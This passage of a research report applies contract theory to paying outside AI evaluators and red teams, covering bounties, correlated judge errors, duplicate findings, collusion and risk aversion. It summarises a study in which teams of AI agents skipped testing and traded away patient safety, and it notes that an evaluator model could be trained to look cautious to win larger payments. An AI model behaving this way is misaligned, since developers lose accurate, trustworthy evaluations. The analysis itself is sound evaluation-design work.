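| All Google programmes, 2025 | under $24,500 per researcher | $250,000 (paid) | over 10 |

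The ratio of 169 overstates the spread of actual payments, since a reward on offer may never have been paid. Rewards for AI flaws have been small. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, reports that OpenAI's safety bounty had given six rewards in total and that the recent average was $250, the minimum. MediaPost's *Google Paid $11.8M In Bug Bounties In 2024* reports that Google paid $55,000 in total for about 150 reports of AI bugs, one in six of which led to important improvements.

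Payments of a few hundred dollars are well within the range where the mean-variance formula works. But a rare top reward makes the formula inaccurate for the whole programme. Suppose 99 findings in 100 earn $250 and the other earns $100,000. For the same evaluator as before, the formula gives a value of −$1,215 per finding, while the exact value is about $450. A long record of findings doesn't average out the luck either, because an evaluator with 100 findings still has a 37 percent chance of never having received the top reward.

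Success in red-teaming contests is also concentrated. Gray Swan, a company that stress-tests AI models for their developers, runs large public ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The top 50 users accounted for about 88 percent of the activity, including the successes, or an average of roughly 150 successes each, compared with 2.5 for everyone else.

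*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier contest in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 succeeded. The average was about 31 successes per person, but few participants were probably close to it if success was as concentrated as in the later contest. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) covers a smaller competition with 11 tasks. More than half of its 504 registrants solved nothing, while a third of the 217 active participants solved everything. These large groups at both ends don't fit a bell curve, which has most people in the middle.

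These figures don't directly measure ν, which covers only an evaluator's luck at a given level of effort. Contest results also reflect differences in skill and hours worked, and the LQG model can handle those differences by giving each evaluator its own cost and noise. The concentration is more of a problem for a developer that can't tell in advance which kind of evaluator it is hiring.

Still, one person's successes are unlikely to be independent of one another. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios, so one good idea can produce many successes. If a contract pays for each success, the evaluator's income depends heavily on whether it has that idea.

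### Prizes for the first finder

Some contest prizes depend on rank or speed rather than the number of findings. In one contest, Gray Swan offered $100 to each of the first 50 newcomers to succeed and $500 to each of the 20 people who found the most over-refusals (refusals of harmless requests). A fixed rate per finding can't reproduce the second prize, because moving from 21st place to 20th adds $500 and rising further adds nothing.

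A prize for the first finder also makes one evaluator's best effort depend on another's. Suppose A and B are looking for the same flaw, each finds it at a rate proportional to its effort, and whoever finds it first gets $50,000. If they work equally hard, A wins half the time. Doubling A's effort raises its chance to two thirds, which adds $8,333 to its expected prize. If B works ten times as hard as A, doubling A's effort adds only $3,788. So A has to guess how hard B is working, which the LQG contract never requires.

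The LQG formulas therefore can't set the size of such a prize, and a designer would need a model of contests. One advantage of ranking evaluators is that the ranking may stay the same when an AI model is unusually hard to break and everyone finds fewer flaws.

### When the flaws run out

Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for linear pay requires the odds to be the same in every period, but in a search for distinct flaws they usually change. For example, in the contest described in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), competitors solved nine of the ten challenges within the first few days and never solved the tenth.

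Suppose a model has ten equally well-hidden flaws. The last one takes ten times as long to find as the first, on average, because at the start the evaluator can find any of the ten. If each flaw earns $10,000, the evaluator expects to earn 90 percent less per hour when looking for the last flaw than when looking for the first, and it may well stop. Paying $100,000 for the last flaw would restore the hourly reward, but nobody knows in advance which flaw is the last.

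Dziemian and colleagues found no such decline. In their contest, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. But the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a reworded attack on the same weakness counted again. They also added new scenarios during the contest. A bounty that pays once per flaw would probably produce results more like those of the contest with ten challenges.

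The odds also change between contracts. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that skilled participants in Gray Swan's first contest in 2024 could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. The company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that developers had since made their models much more robust and that fewer people were now able and willing to attack them. A developer that estimates an evaluator's likely results from 2024 data will expect too many findings and set the fixed sum too low.

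### Linear pay without normal noise

Results from robustness theory support linear pay without assuming that test results are Gaussian. Carroll (2015) proves a guarantee for a payer who doesn't know all the agent's options. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) considers a payer who knows the average result at each level of effort but nothing else about the distribution, and who wants the contract that does best in the worst case.

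The proof is short when there is a single signal with a minimum and a maximum, such as the share of planted flaws an evaluator finds. Any contract can be compared with the linear contract that pays the same at those two extremes. If all results lie at the extremes, the two contracts pay the same. Average pay under the linear contract depends only on the average result, so it does equally well under every other distribution with that average. The original contract may do worse under some of those distributions, so its worst case can't be better than the linear contract's. Zuo proves the same result for several signals.

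Carroll's and Zuo's arguments both assume that the payer and the agent care only about average money and that payments can't be negative. In the LQG model, evaluators are risk-averse and may end up owing money. Both approaches recommend pay that rises in a straight line with the result, but these differences lead them to different rates. Under the first set of assumptions, an evaluator with effort cost ca²/2 chooses effort a when the rate is ca, so its average pay is ca². A developer that gains 1 per unit of effort therefore maximises a − ca², which gives a best effort of 1/(2c) and a best rate of one half.

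This rate contains neither γ nor ν, so it matches the LQG rate of 0.5 for γ = c = ν = 1 only by coincidence. The two approaches give different rates even when the evaluator is indifferent to risk, in which case the LQG rate is 1. In the LQG model, the developer can recover the cost of a high rate by making the fixed payment negative. When payments can't be negative, a higher rate lets the evaluator keep more of the money, so the developer accepts less effort.

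Carroll's rate depends on what the developer already knows the evaluator can do. Suppose the only known approach produces results worth $100,000 and costs the evaluator $16,000. With a share α of the results, the evaluator can earn 100,000α − 16,000. It would switch to an unknown approach only if it earned at least as much, so the new results must be worth at least 100,000 − 16,000/α on average. The developer keeps 1 − α of this, which gives it the highest guarantee, $36,000, at α = 0.4. If the known approach cost $4,000, the best share would be 0.2.

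These results suit a large testing firm that can absorb a bad year but won't sign a contract under which it might owe money. They are less helpful for a lone researcher hunting a large bounty. For the flaw worth $255,000, a rate of one half would set the prize at about $127,500 instead of $50,000 but raise the risk-averse researcher's effort by only about 9 percent. Zuo's payer also has to know the average result at each level of effort, which in red teaming depends on how many flaws the model has.

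Zuo also shows that if any team member's pay is not linear in the team's output, the only outcome that is stable under every possible distribution is for nobody to work. This assumes a single joint output that drops to zero if any member is idle. Outside evaluators usually produce separate reports, and one idle evaluator doesn't make the others' findings worthless, so the result probably has little relevance here.

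### Checks to run on past results

A developer with records from earlier contracts can test most of this before offering a new one. The most direct check is to calculate what the proposed contract would have paid in each past case and compute both certainty equivalents from those payments. But if each of 50 past contracts had a 2 percent chance of a bounty, there is a 36 percent chance that nobody earned one, and the data would then show no risk from the bounty. The developer should therefore add a plausible number of large payments by hand and see how much the two certainty equivalents differ.

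A quicker check is to divide the largest single payment by the evaluator's risk tolerance. If payments arrive independently and the ratio is below about one half, the mean-variance formula undervalues them by at most 5 percent.

For test scores, the designer should look at whether cases from the same source tend to succeed or fail together. With V cases per source and a correlation of ρ between them, the textbook formula multiplies the variance by

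1 + (V − 1)ρ.

Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the maths templates, which gives a factor of 7.7 for ten variants each. This still understated the increase in the standard deviation by about a fifth because it ignored the limited pool of templates. A fuller formula came within a few percent. For the coding tasks, the results of ten earlier systems predicted the increase for a typical new system to within about 3 percent, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. Qiu warns that a good fit doesn't prove that shared sources cause the extra variance. In another maths test, the extra variance disappeared once every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, so a designer should fix the mix before estimating ρ.

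To see whether flaws are running out, the designer can plot each evaluator's total findings against hours worked. If the line flattens, the odds of finding another flaw are falling. Each evaluator needs a separate plot because, in pooled data, newcomers with fresh ideas can hide a slowdown among everyone else. The same records can show whether scores vary less when evaluators work longer, which would mean that effort changes the noise as well as the average.

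## When evaluators test the same model: shared errors, duplicates and collusion

Ben Tahar and colleagues acknowledge that the signals in their field may be directly correlated, but set this aside to focus on the risk from the traded asset. Independence is harder to defend for AI evaluators. Two red teams that attack the same model face the same quirks and limits on access, and they often start from the same public benchmarks. If the model is unusually well protected, both teams will get poor results.

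### How often evaluators make the same mistakes

The best measurements of shared errors concern AI judges, language models that grade other models' answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,000 examples. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine together carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling e-commerce data, estimates that its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

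More accurate models may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. The correlation between their errors was 0.56 on a general benchmark and 0.60 on a safety dataset. On the safety dataset, the majority vote of the three was right 68 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the average single judge. The errors of ten judges built from small open-weight models had a correlation of only about 0.2 on the general benchmark, though these judges were much less accurate.

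Studies disagree on how much a developer gains by using judge models from different companies. *SynthAVE* reports a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between providers among the strongest models. Mixing strong and weak models made a bigger difference. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was 0.07, and adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8.

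None of this work covers red teams or human experts. It also measures the correlation between errors on single yes-or-no questions, whereas a contract depends on the correlation between total scores. The two correlations are equal if the developer draws test cases at random and gives every evaluator the same ones. If each evaluator gets different cases, this source of correlation disappears.

### Paying for relative performance

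Suppose two equal evaluators, A and B, have noise with correlation r, and the developer is indifferent to risk. A receives f + bx_A + hx_B. A still can't influence B's signal, so the developer can choose h purely to reduce A's risk. B's result then serves as a hedge, as the traded asset did. The variance of A's pay, ν²(b² + 2rbh + h²), is smallest at

h = −rb,

and the best own-signal rate becomes

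b = 1/[1 + γcν²(1 − r²)].

Economists call this relative performance pay. It protects A from part of the loss when the model is hard to test for everyone.

For example, if γ, c and ν are 1 and r is 0.6, the own-signal rate is 0.61 and the cross-signal rate is −0.37. If the model is so robust that both evaluators' results fall $100,000 short of what they expected, A loses about $24,000, compared with $50,000 under a separate contract with a rate of 0.5. Relative pay therefore makes payment per finding less harsh on a diligent team that tests a robust model. It also raises the surplus per evaluator from 0.25 to 0.30.

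In a large group, the same developer would pay each evaluator for the difference between its own result and the group average, at a rate of 1/[1 + γcν²(1 − r)].

Shared errors make evaluators' pay less risky but their verdicts less informative, so a developer that hired evaluators who think alike would save on risk premiums but learn less about its model. Kohli uses the same formula as Hossain and colleagues, in which n evaluators with correlation r provide as much information as n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent ones, so three with a correlation of 0.56 provide as much as 1.4.

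### When the developer is cautious too

A risk-averse developer has the opposite reason to use cross-signal rates. With independent signals, it gives A a positive rate on B's results in order to pass on some of B's luck. Repeating the derivation with correlated noise and two equal evaluators gives

h = −rb + γ_P(1 + r)u/(2γ),

where u = 1 − b − h is the share of each signal's luck that the developer keeps. The term −rb comes from comparing the evaluators, and the other term comes from sharing the developer's risk.

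The table sets γ, c and ν to 1. Each cell gives the own-signal rate and then the cross-signal rate.

| Correlation r | Developer indifferent to risk | γ_P = 2, luck worth its face value | γ_P = 2, luck worth nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0 | 0.60, +0.20 | 0.40, −0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.54, −0.22 | 0.66, +0.09 | 0.49, −0.37 |
| 0.62 | 0.62, −0.38 | 0.72, 0.00 | 0.59, −0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.74, −0.59 | 0.81, −0.11 | 0.72, −0.67 |

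In the column where luck is worth its face value, the cross-signal rate changes sign near r = 0.62, where the comparison term is −0.45 and the risk-sharing term is +0.45. Both terms grow in size with r. The risk-sharing term grows because the two evaluators' luck averages out less, which leaves the developer with more risk to pass on. But it grows more slowly than the comparison term because A already bears much of B's luck through A's own signal, so giving A more of it is less useful. By r = 0.8, the comparison term is −0.65 and the risk-sharing term is +0.54.

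The rate turns negative when the correlation r exceeds the value at which γ_P(1 − r²) = 2r. This threshold depends heavily on the developer's risk aversion, γ_P. It is 0.90 at γ_P = 10 and 0.05 at γ_P = 0.1. A large company, whose γ_P is close to zero, can use the formula for a risk-neutral developer.

With 400 test items, Hossain and colleagues report a correlation of 0.56, with a 95 percent interval of 0.42 to 0.68. A more cautious developer, with γ_P = 2 and data of similar quality, couldn't tell whether A should gain or lose when B does well. At correlations in that range the best cross-signal rate is close to zero, so the developer loses little by leaving it out.

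If pay depends on accuracy, which is what the research on AI judges measures, the sign is no longer uncertain, and the cross-signal rate is negative at every positive correlation. Luck then has no value to the developer, so making the total payment less variable and comparing the evaluators are both reasons to pay A less when B does well.

### More evaluators, but the same risk

With independent signals, a developer that cares about the average result can reduce its risk almost to zero by hiring more evaluators. Correlation puts a floor under that risk. The average of n signals has variance

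ν²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n,

which approaches rν² instead of zero. At Kohli's correlation of 0.39, the average over any number of evaluators keeps at least 39 percent of the variance of a single signal. The next table shows the developer's net value per evaluator under the best contract, with γ_P = 2 and luck worth its face value.

| Number of evaluators | Independent signals | r = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
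| 2 | 0.200 | 0.154 |
| 10 | 0.241 | 0.174 |
| No limit | 0.250 | 0.181 |

However many evaluators with correlated errors the developer hires, it gets less value from each than it would from two independent ones.

The effect is worse for a developer that worries about its total budget. If the coefficient on the total is 1 and the signals are independent, a hundred evaluators who share one another's risk are worth 0.249 each. At r = 0.39 the value falls to 0.117 each, which is less than the 0.167 from hiring one evaluator alone. Cross-signal rates can spread B's private luck over 99 colleagues, but they can't spread the shared luck because every evaluator already has it.

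### Duplicate findings

Evaluators of one model also find the same flaws, and a developer rarely benefits much from hearing about a flaw twice. Suppose learning about a flaw is worth $10,000 to the developer, and evaluator B finds half of the flaws. Only half of evaluator A's findings are then new, on average, so A's average finding is worth $5,000.

| What the developer pays for a flaw | A's average pay per finding |
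|---|---|
| $10,000 to everyone who reports it | $10,000 |
| $10,000, split if both report it | $7,500 |
| $10,000, but only if nobody else reports it | $5,000 |

The last rule pays A exactly what A adds, so a risk-neutral evaluator will put in the right amount of effort. The other two rules pay too much for flaws that B would have found anyway. But under the last rule, A's pay falls when B works harder, so A has to guess B's effort, as in a contest to find a flaw first. Two evaluators who discover the same flaw would also gain by agreeing that only one will report it.

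Such an agreement would destroy useful information, because the developer can use an honest overlap to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose A reports 20 flaws and B reports 15, of which 10 are the same. A found two thirds of the flaws B found, so if the two searched independently, A probably found about two thirds of all the flaws. That implies a total of about 30, and since the evaluators have reported 25 different ones, about five remain undiscovered. If A and B used similar tools, their lists will overlap more than they would if the searches were independent, and the developer will underestimate how many flaws remain. The developer could reasonably pay a small fee for duplicates to keep the overlap honest, but it should trust the estimate only if the evaluators' methods really differ.

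Duplication is a spillover between evaluators, since one evaluator's work lowers the value of another's. Alonso Alvarez and colleagues recommend steeper pay for those who help others most. By the same rule, an evaluator whose findings mostly repeat other people's should get a lower rate. No simple formula covers a case where each finding's value depends on what everyone else finds, but a designer could try the numerical method of Galanti and colleagues, who name relative performance pay with common shocks among its possible uses.

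### The gaps between evaluators

The simplest way to avoid duplicates is to divide up the testing, so that one team tests for help with cyberattacks, another for help with biological weapons and a third for manipulation. But then nobody is paid to look for dangers that fall between these areas, and evaluators may ignore the ones they happen to notice.

AI agents do seem to behave this way in teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a manager split the job among eight coders. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000, but it could not do both.

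The teams usually gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and no more than about 5 points for the two least capable ones. A good result on one task didn't predict a good result on another. On the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

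Diffusion of responsibility explained much of the sepsis result. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they found fewer failures, and they were less likely to try to fix those they found. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the estimated gap across all the models from 24 points to 4. The link was weaker for the news task.

Asking the coders to review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't reliably close it either. The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

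Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's Claude models, and had them build software rather than act as outside evaluators. The agents earned no money, so the results can't show how an AI evaluator would respond to a bonus. They suggest that a developer who divides the evaluation of a model among several AI evaluators should make one of them responsible for the whole evaluation and let it see what the others have found. A flat fee suits that job because, as with some other work, nobody can count what it produces.

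### Help and sabotage

Relative performance pay is safe only if evaluators can't affect one another's results. Suppose A can spend effort e on changing B's signal, at a cost of ke²/2. With a cross-signal rate of h, A chooses

e = h/k.

A therefore helps B if the rate is positive and damages B's work if it is negative. Few red teams could break into a rival's work, but a team could easily stop sharing attacks that others might build on.

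The developer can allow for this when it sets the rate. If it is indifferent to risk and a change in B's signal is worth its face value, the best cross-signal rate is negative only when

k > (1 + γcν²)/(γν²r).

With r = 0.6 and the other coefficients at 1, the best cross-signal rate is negative only if influencing B's result is more than 3.3 times as costly to A as improving A's own. If it is ten times as costly, the best rate is −0.22, compared with −0.37 when A cannot influence B's result at all. If it is only twice as costly, A should earn more when B does well, even though the errors in their results are strongly correlated.

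Some evaluators also want to beat the others for its own sake, particularly where red teams compete on public leaderboards. Élie and Possamaï model this in *Contracting theory with competitive interacting agents*, where each agent can help or harm the others' projects and the projects may be correlated. An agent with a competitiveness of 0.5 values beating the others' average by $1,000 as much as a payment of $500. When agents compare themselves with this average, the best contract is still linear in everyone's final results.

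The contract can encourage agents to damage a project. In a two-agent example where the payer can dictate effort, if one agent's competitiveness exceeds the other's by more than 1, the payer wants both agents to improve the more competitive agent's project and damage the other one. Winning is part of the competitive agent's reward, so the payer saves more on that agent's pay than it loses on the damaged project. Élie and Possamaï find that the less competitive agent may also work against its own project when effort is hidden. They conclude that a payer should hire agents who differ in competitiveness, assuming it can observe their competitiveness.

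A developer that followed this advice would pay an evaluator to find fewer flaws so that a prouder rival could come first. The model includes the results the payer loses and the pay it saves, but not the harm that an undiscovered flaw could do to the public.

### Collusion

Relative performance pay also rewards evaluators for agreeing to work less. At r = 0.8, a developer indifferent to risk sets the rates at 0.74 and −0.59. Each extra unit of effort by A then raises A's pay by 0.74 and lowers B's by 0.59, so the pair gains only 0.15. Two evaluators who could watch each other and enforce a deal would both cut their effort from 0.74 to 0.15. With money in units of $100,000, each would save about $26,000 in effort and lose about $9,000 in pay, while the developer would lose work worth about $59,000 from each of them.

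Barlo and Özdoğan (2014), in *Optimality of Linearity with Collusion and Renegotiation*, study a payer who can't prevent such deals. Their agents see one another's effort and can enforce side contracts, which they may renegotiate at any time. The payer sees only one joint result at the end. Because everyone has CARA preferences, agents who share risk efficiently behave like a single agent, whose risk-aversion coefficient is

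1/(1/γ_1 + 1/γ_2 + …).

The payer can therefore write one contract for the whole team, and a linear one is optimal. The payer then divides the team's pay, net of effort costs, among the agents in proportion to 1/γ_i. Every agent then ranks the options as the team does, so no deal among all of them can improve on the contract. The payer doesn't need to know who has the most bargaining power.

For two equal evaluators and a developer indifferent to risk, the same reasoning gives a rate on the joint result of

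1/[1 + γcν²(1 + r)/2].

Each evaluator's effort is this rate divided by c. The evaluators can hold each other to the agreed effort, so the free-riding that weakened the equal bonus pool is no longer a problem.

| Correlation r | Surplus per evaluator, relative pay without collusion | Surplus per evaluator, team contract |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

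When the correlation is below 0.5, the developer does better if the evaluators can cooperate, because they insure each other. Above 0.5, they share too much luck for insurance to help much, and the developer would rather compare them. In an earlier version of the paper, Barlo and Özdoğan (2011) say that the effect of side contracts on the payer is unclear in general.

Several conditions of the theorem fit AI evaluation badly. It assumes that agents can't communicate with the payer, but outside evaluators routinely send the developer reports. With communication, the payer might get agents to report on one another and do as well as if it could observe their effort, at least in a one-off contract. The theorem also considers only deals that every agent accepts, so it doesn't cover two evaluators colluding against a third. And evaluators in different organisations usually can't see how hard the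 others are working, which makes both collusion and useful cooperation more difficult.

The developer also has to know every evaluator's risk aversion, because the division of the team's pay depends on it.

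## Estimating risk aversion, and what happens when it is wrong

A developer can count an evaluator's findings and estimate the noise in its scores from past tests, but it can't observe the evaluator's risk aversion, γ. Almost every rate computed so far depends on γ. Asking evaluators won't reliably reveal it, because they gain by exaggerating. In the one-evaluator contract with c = ν = 1, an evaluator with γ = 1 that convinces the developer it has γ = 3 gains an extra 0.0625, or $6,250 if money is in units of $100,000.

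### Lottery questions

The usual laboratory method offers people a gamble or a sure payment and raises the sure payment until they switch. Suppose a freelance red-teamer is indifferent between a guaranteed $20,000 and a coin flip that pays $50,000 or nothing. Under CARA,

e^(−20,000γ) = ½ + ½e^(−50,000γ),

which gives a γ of about 0.0000164 per dollar, or 1.64 per $100,000. With c = ν = 1, the best rate for this person is 0.38.

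Few developers will stake $50,000 on a questionnaire, but small stakes give absurd estimates of γ. Someone who is indifferent between $4 and a coin flip for $10 is just as cautious in proportion to the stakes, but the equation now gives a γ of 0.082 per dollar. A person with that γ would value a coin flip for $1 million at $8.43. Nobody behaves like this, so the lottery has to involve sums close to those in the contract.

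Lottery answers also change from one occasion to the next. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled 358 measures of risk preference from about 579,000 people who had answered the same questions more than once. Their estimates of reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, averaged 0.61 for questions about how willing people are to take risks, but only 0.25 for behavioural tasks such as lotteries.

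With a reliability of 0.25, a developer should move an unusual answer three quarters of the way back towards the average. If evaluators have an average γ of 1 and one evaluator's choices imply 3, the best guess for that evaluator's γ is 1.5. Longer questionnaires may not help much, since the number of items in a measure explained less than 0.1 percent of the variation in stability. The survey questions are more reliable, but they place a person on a scale from "avoids risks" to "takes risks", and no formula converts a position on that scale into a γ per dollar. The measures also agreed poorly with one another, so they may not be measuring the same thing.

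Predicting people's choices with a language model looks no better. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked two OpenAI models to predict the lottery choices of survey respondents in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing from their demographic details. Both models predicted more cautious choices than the respondents made, so a developer that relied on them would have set γ too high. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, the predictions were less accurate in Chinese than in English.

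### Evidence from past contracts

Past contracts have the right stakes, but an evaluator's results under them contain no information about its risk aversion, γ. Effort under a linear contract is b/c, so evaluators who differ only in risk aversion produce the same results on average. The results help the developer estimate c. To learn about γ, the developer has to look at which contracts the evaluator accepted and refused.

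Suppose an evaluator could earn a sure $100,000 elsewhere but turned down a contract whose pay, after the cost of effort, averaged $130,000 with a standard deviation of $100,000. Its risk premium for that contract was more than $30,000, so γ is above 0.6 per $100,000. If it accepted another contract with the same average but a standard deviation of $50,000, γ is below 2.4 per $100,000. For c = ν = 1, the best rate is then between 0.29 and 0.63.

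More decisions would narrow the range if the evaluator made them because of the risk. Many refusals have other causes. For example, METR takes no money from AI companies, so its refusal of a bonus would not help us estimate γ.

### Nonprofits, companies and freelancers

For organisations, a designer can start from the rule of thumb Smith reports, that a firm's risk tolerance (1/γ) is about a sixth of its equity. The table applies it to an imaginary nonprofit with $3 million in reserves and an imaginary company with $120 million in equity. The freelancer has the same $20,000 risk tolerance as the bounty hunter in the earlier example.

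| Evaluator | Risk tolerance | γ per $100,000 | Best rate for c = ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded company | $20 million | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| Small nonprofit | $500,000 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| Freelance red-teamer | $20,000 | 5 | 0.17 |

The differences are so large that even a crude guess for each evaluator is better than using one γ for everybody. But the rule probably underestimates the nonprofit's risk aversion. A nonprofit can't distribute a windfall to owners, and a bad year may force it to close, so it has less to gain from a gamble than a company with the same reserves.

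In an organisation, the people who accept the risk often don't do the testing. A funded company may willingly sign a contract with a rate of 0.995 and still pay its testers flat salaries. Its managers then have a strong incentive, but the testers have one only if the managers pass it on.

### AI evaluators

An AI evaluator normally has no money of its own, so its operator bears the risk in its pay. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, argue for modelling AI agents as though they maximised payment minus cost, because the providers are mostly profit-seeking companies and agents may take on the provider's goals by design or through training. On this view, the relevant risk aversion γ is the provider's, which is close to zero for a large company.

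They admit that AI agents' response to incentives is less clear than people's and depends on training. Their main example is a decline in the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on complex tasks. Claude Code's creator attributed the decline to letting the model set its own thinking time and changing the default effort level to medium. The example shows that a provider can change effort with a setting, but not that the agent itself responds to pay.

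Another approach is to measure the model's own attitude to risk. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested 54 models from six companies using psychological surveys, lottery choices and risky dilemmas that people had written about their own lives. Among the 29 models that were competent and consistent enough to analyse, the surveys predicted how risky a model's advice on the dilemmas would be, but the lotteries did not. So for AI systems too, lotteries are the less useful measure, even though they are the one that would give a γ in dollars.

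Lotteries with a top prize of $10 hardly distinguished between models, because many of them treated the choice as a maths problem and picked the higher average. Differences appeared only with prizes of at least $1,000. But choices involving large prizes provide little information about contracts of ordinary size. Claude Opus 5 recommended a certain $30,000 over a 1 percent chance of $10 million. Under CARA, that choice implies only that γ is above about 0.03 per $100,000, so when c = ν = 1 the rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.97.

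The lottery prompts also asked the model to advise a user about their money. A model that recommends the safe option may be careful with other people's money without being sensitive to its own rewards.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios with stated average returns and standard deviations. All twelve were risk-averse, but the highest estimate of risk aversion was nearly four times the lowest. By these estimates, the least risk-averse model would exchange a portfolio with a 5 percent return and a standard deviation of 10 percent for one with a standard deviation of 20 percent if the return rose by about 1 percentage point, while the most risk-averse would require about 4.

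These estimates can't go straight into a contract either, because the prompts never stated the size of the portfolio. If it was worth $1 million, the least risk-averse model's γ would be about 0.06 per $100,000. If it was worth $10,000, γ would be about 6 per $100,000. The models' answers also depended on details that shouldn't matter. Most models favoured one label when both portfolios were identical, and adding a clearly worse third portfolio changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two. Each answer was a single token, so the study measured immediate responses rather than considered choices.

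Buchanan and Foster also trained a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, to have a chosen level of risk aversion. They aimed for coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.0045 and measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 on new portfolios. An operator can therefore partly choose its evaluator's γ. If it expected a developer to measure γ this way, it could train the evaluator to look cautious and then collect a larger fixed sum. Buchanan and Foster didn't test whether such training changes how hard a model works.

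### The cost of a wrong guess

Suppose the developer believes that γ is 1 when it is really 3, with c = ν = 1. It sets the rate at 0.5, and the evaluator's effort would be 0.5, as the developer expects. But the true risk premium is 0.375, while the developer estimated 0.125. The contract is therefore worth 0.25 less to the evaluator than its outside option, so the evaluator turns it down.

If the developer then adds 0.25 to the fixed sum, the evaluator signs, but the surplus is zero. With the correct rate of 0.25, the surplus would have been 0.125. So a developer whose offer is refused should consider lowering the rate before offering more money.

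For any values of c and ν, the share of the best surplus that a wrong rate destroys is

((b − b*)/b*)²,

where b* is the best rate. A rate 20 percent too high or too low loses only 4 percent of the surplus, while a rate twice as high as it should be loses all of it. The next table keeps the same mistake about γ and varies the noise, assuming that the developer raises the fixed sum until the evaluator signs.

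| Noise ν | Rate chosen for γ = 1 | Best rate for γ = 3 | Best surplus | Surplus after the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 | −0.06 |

The mistake reduces the surplus by 16 percent when signals are precise, but when they are noisy, the developer would do better to pay a flat fee. Better tests are therefore worth more to a developer that is unsure about γ, and improving them may be easier than estimating an evaluator's risk aversion.

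The opposite mistake, overestimating risk aversion, is harder to notice because the results match the developer's predictions. If the developer believes that γ is 3 when it is 1, it offers a rate of 0.25 and a larger fixed sum than necessary. The evaluator signs, works exactly as hard as the developer predicted, and keeps an extra 0.0625. The developer gets the net value of 0.125 that it expected, but it could have had 0.25.

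Refusals also change who does the testing. Evaluators with a γ of 1 or less will sign a contract designed for γ = 1, and the rest will refuse. In the model, those who sign work as hard as anyone would at that rate, so the developer sees nothing wrong. But by the rough figures above, they will mostly be well-funded companies, while those who refuse will mostly be freelancers. If companies of the same kind use similar tools and miss similar flaws, misjudging risk aversion will make the developer's evaluations less informative.

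### Letting evaluators choose from a menu

Instead of estimating γ, a developer can offer several contracts and let each evaluator pick one, which economists call screening. Suppose half of the evaluators have γ = 1 and half have γ = 3, and the developer knows the proportions but not which evaluators have which γ. Suppose also that the developer is risk-neutral and that c = ν = 1.

| Offer | Who signs | Own-signal rate | Developer's net value per evaluator approached |
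|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contracts, with γ known | Everyone | 0.50 and 0.25 | 0.188 |
| One contract, designed for γ = 1 | Only those with γ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| One contract, designed for γ = 3 | Everyone | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Menu of two contracts | Everyone | 0.50 and 0.17 | 0.167 |

The menu recovers two thirds of what the developer loses by not knowing γ. Both of its contracts have a fixed sum of r + 0.028, so they differ only in the rate. A cautious evaluator picks the rate of 0.17, because 0.50 would leave it 0.22 worse off than its outside option. A bold evaluator in this example is indifferent between the two, because the gain from working harder exactly offsets the extra risk. A small addition to the fixed sum of the 0.50 contract is therefore enough to make it choose that contract.

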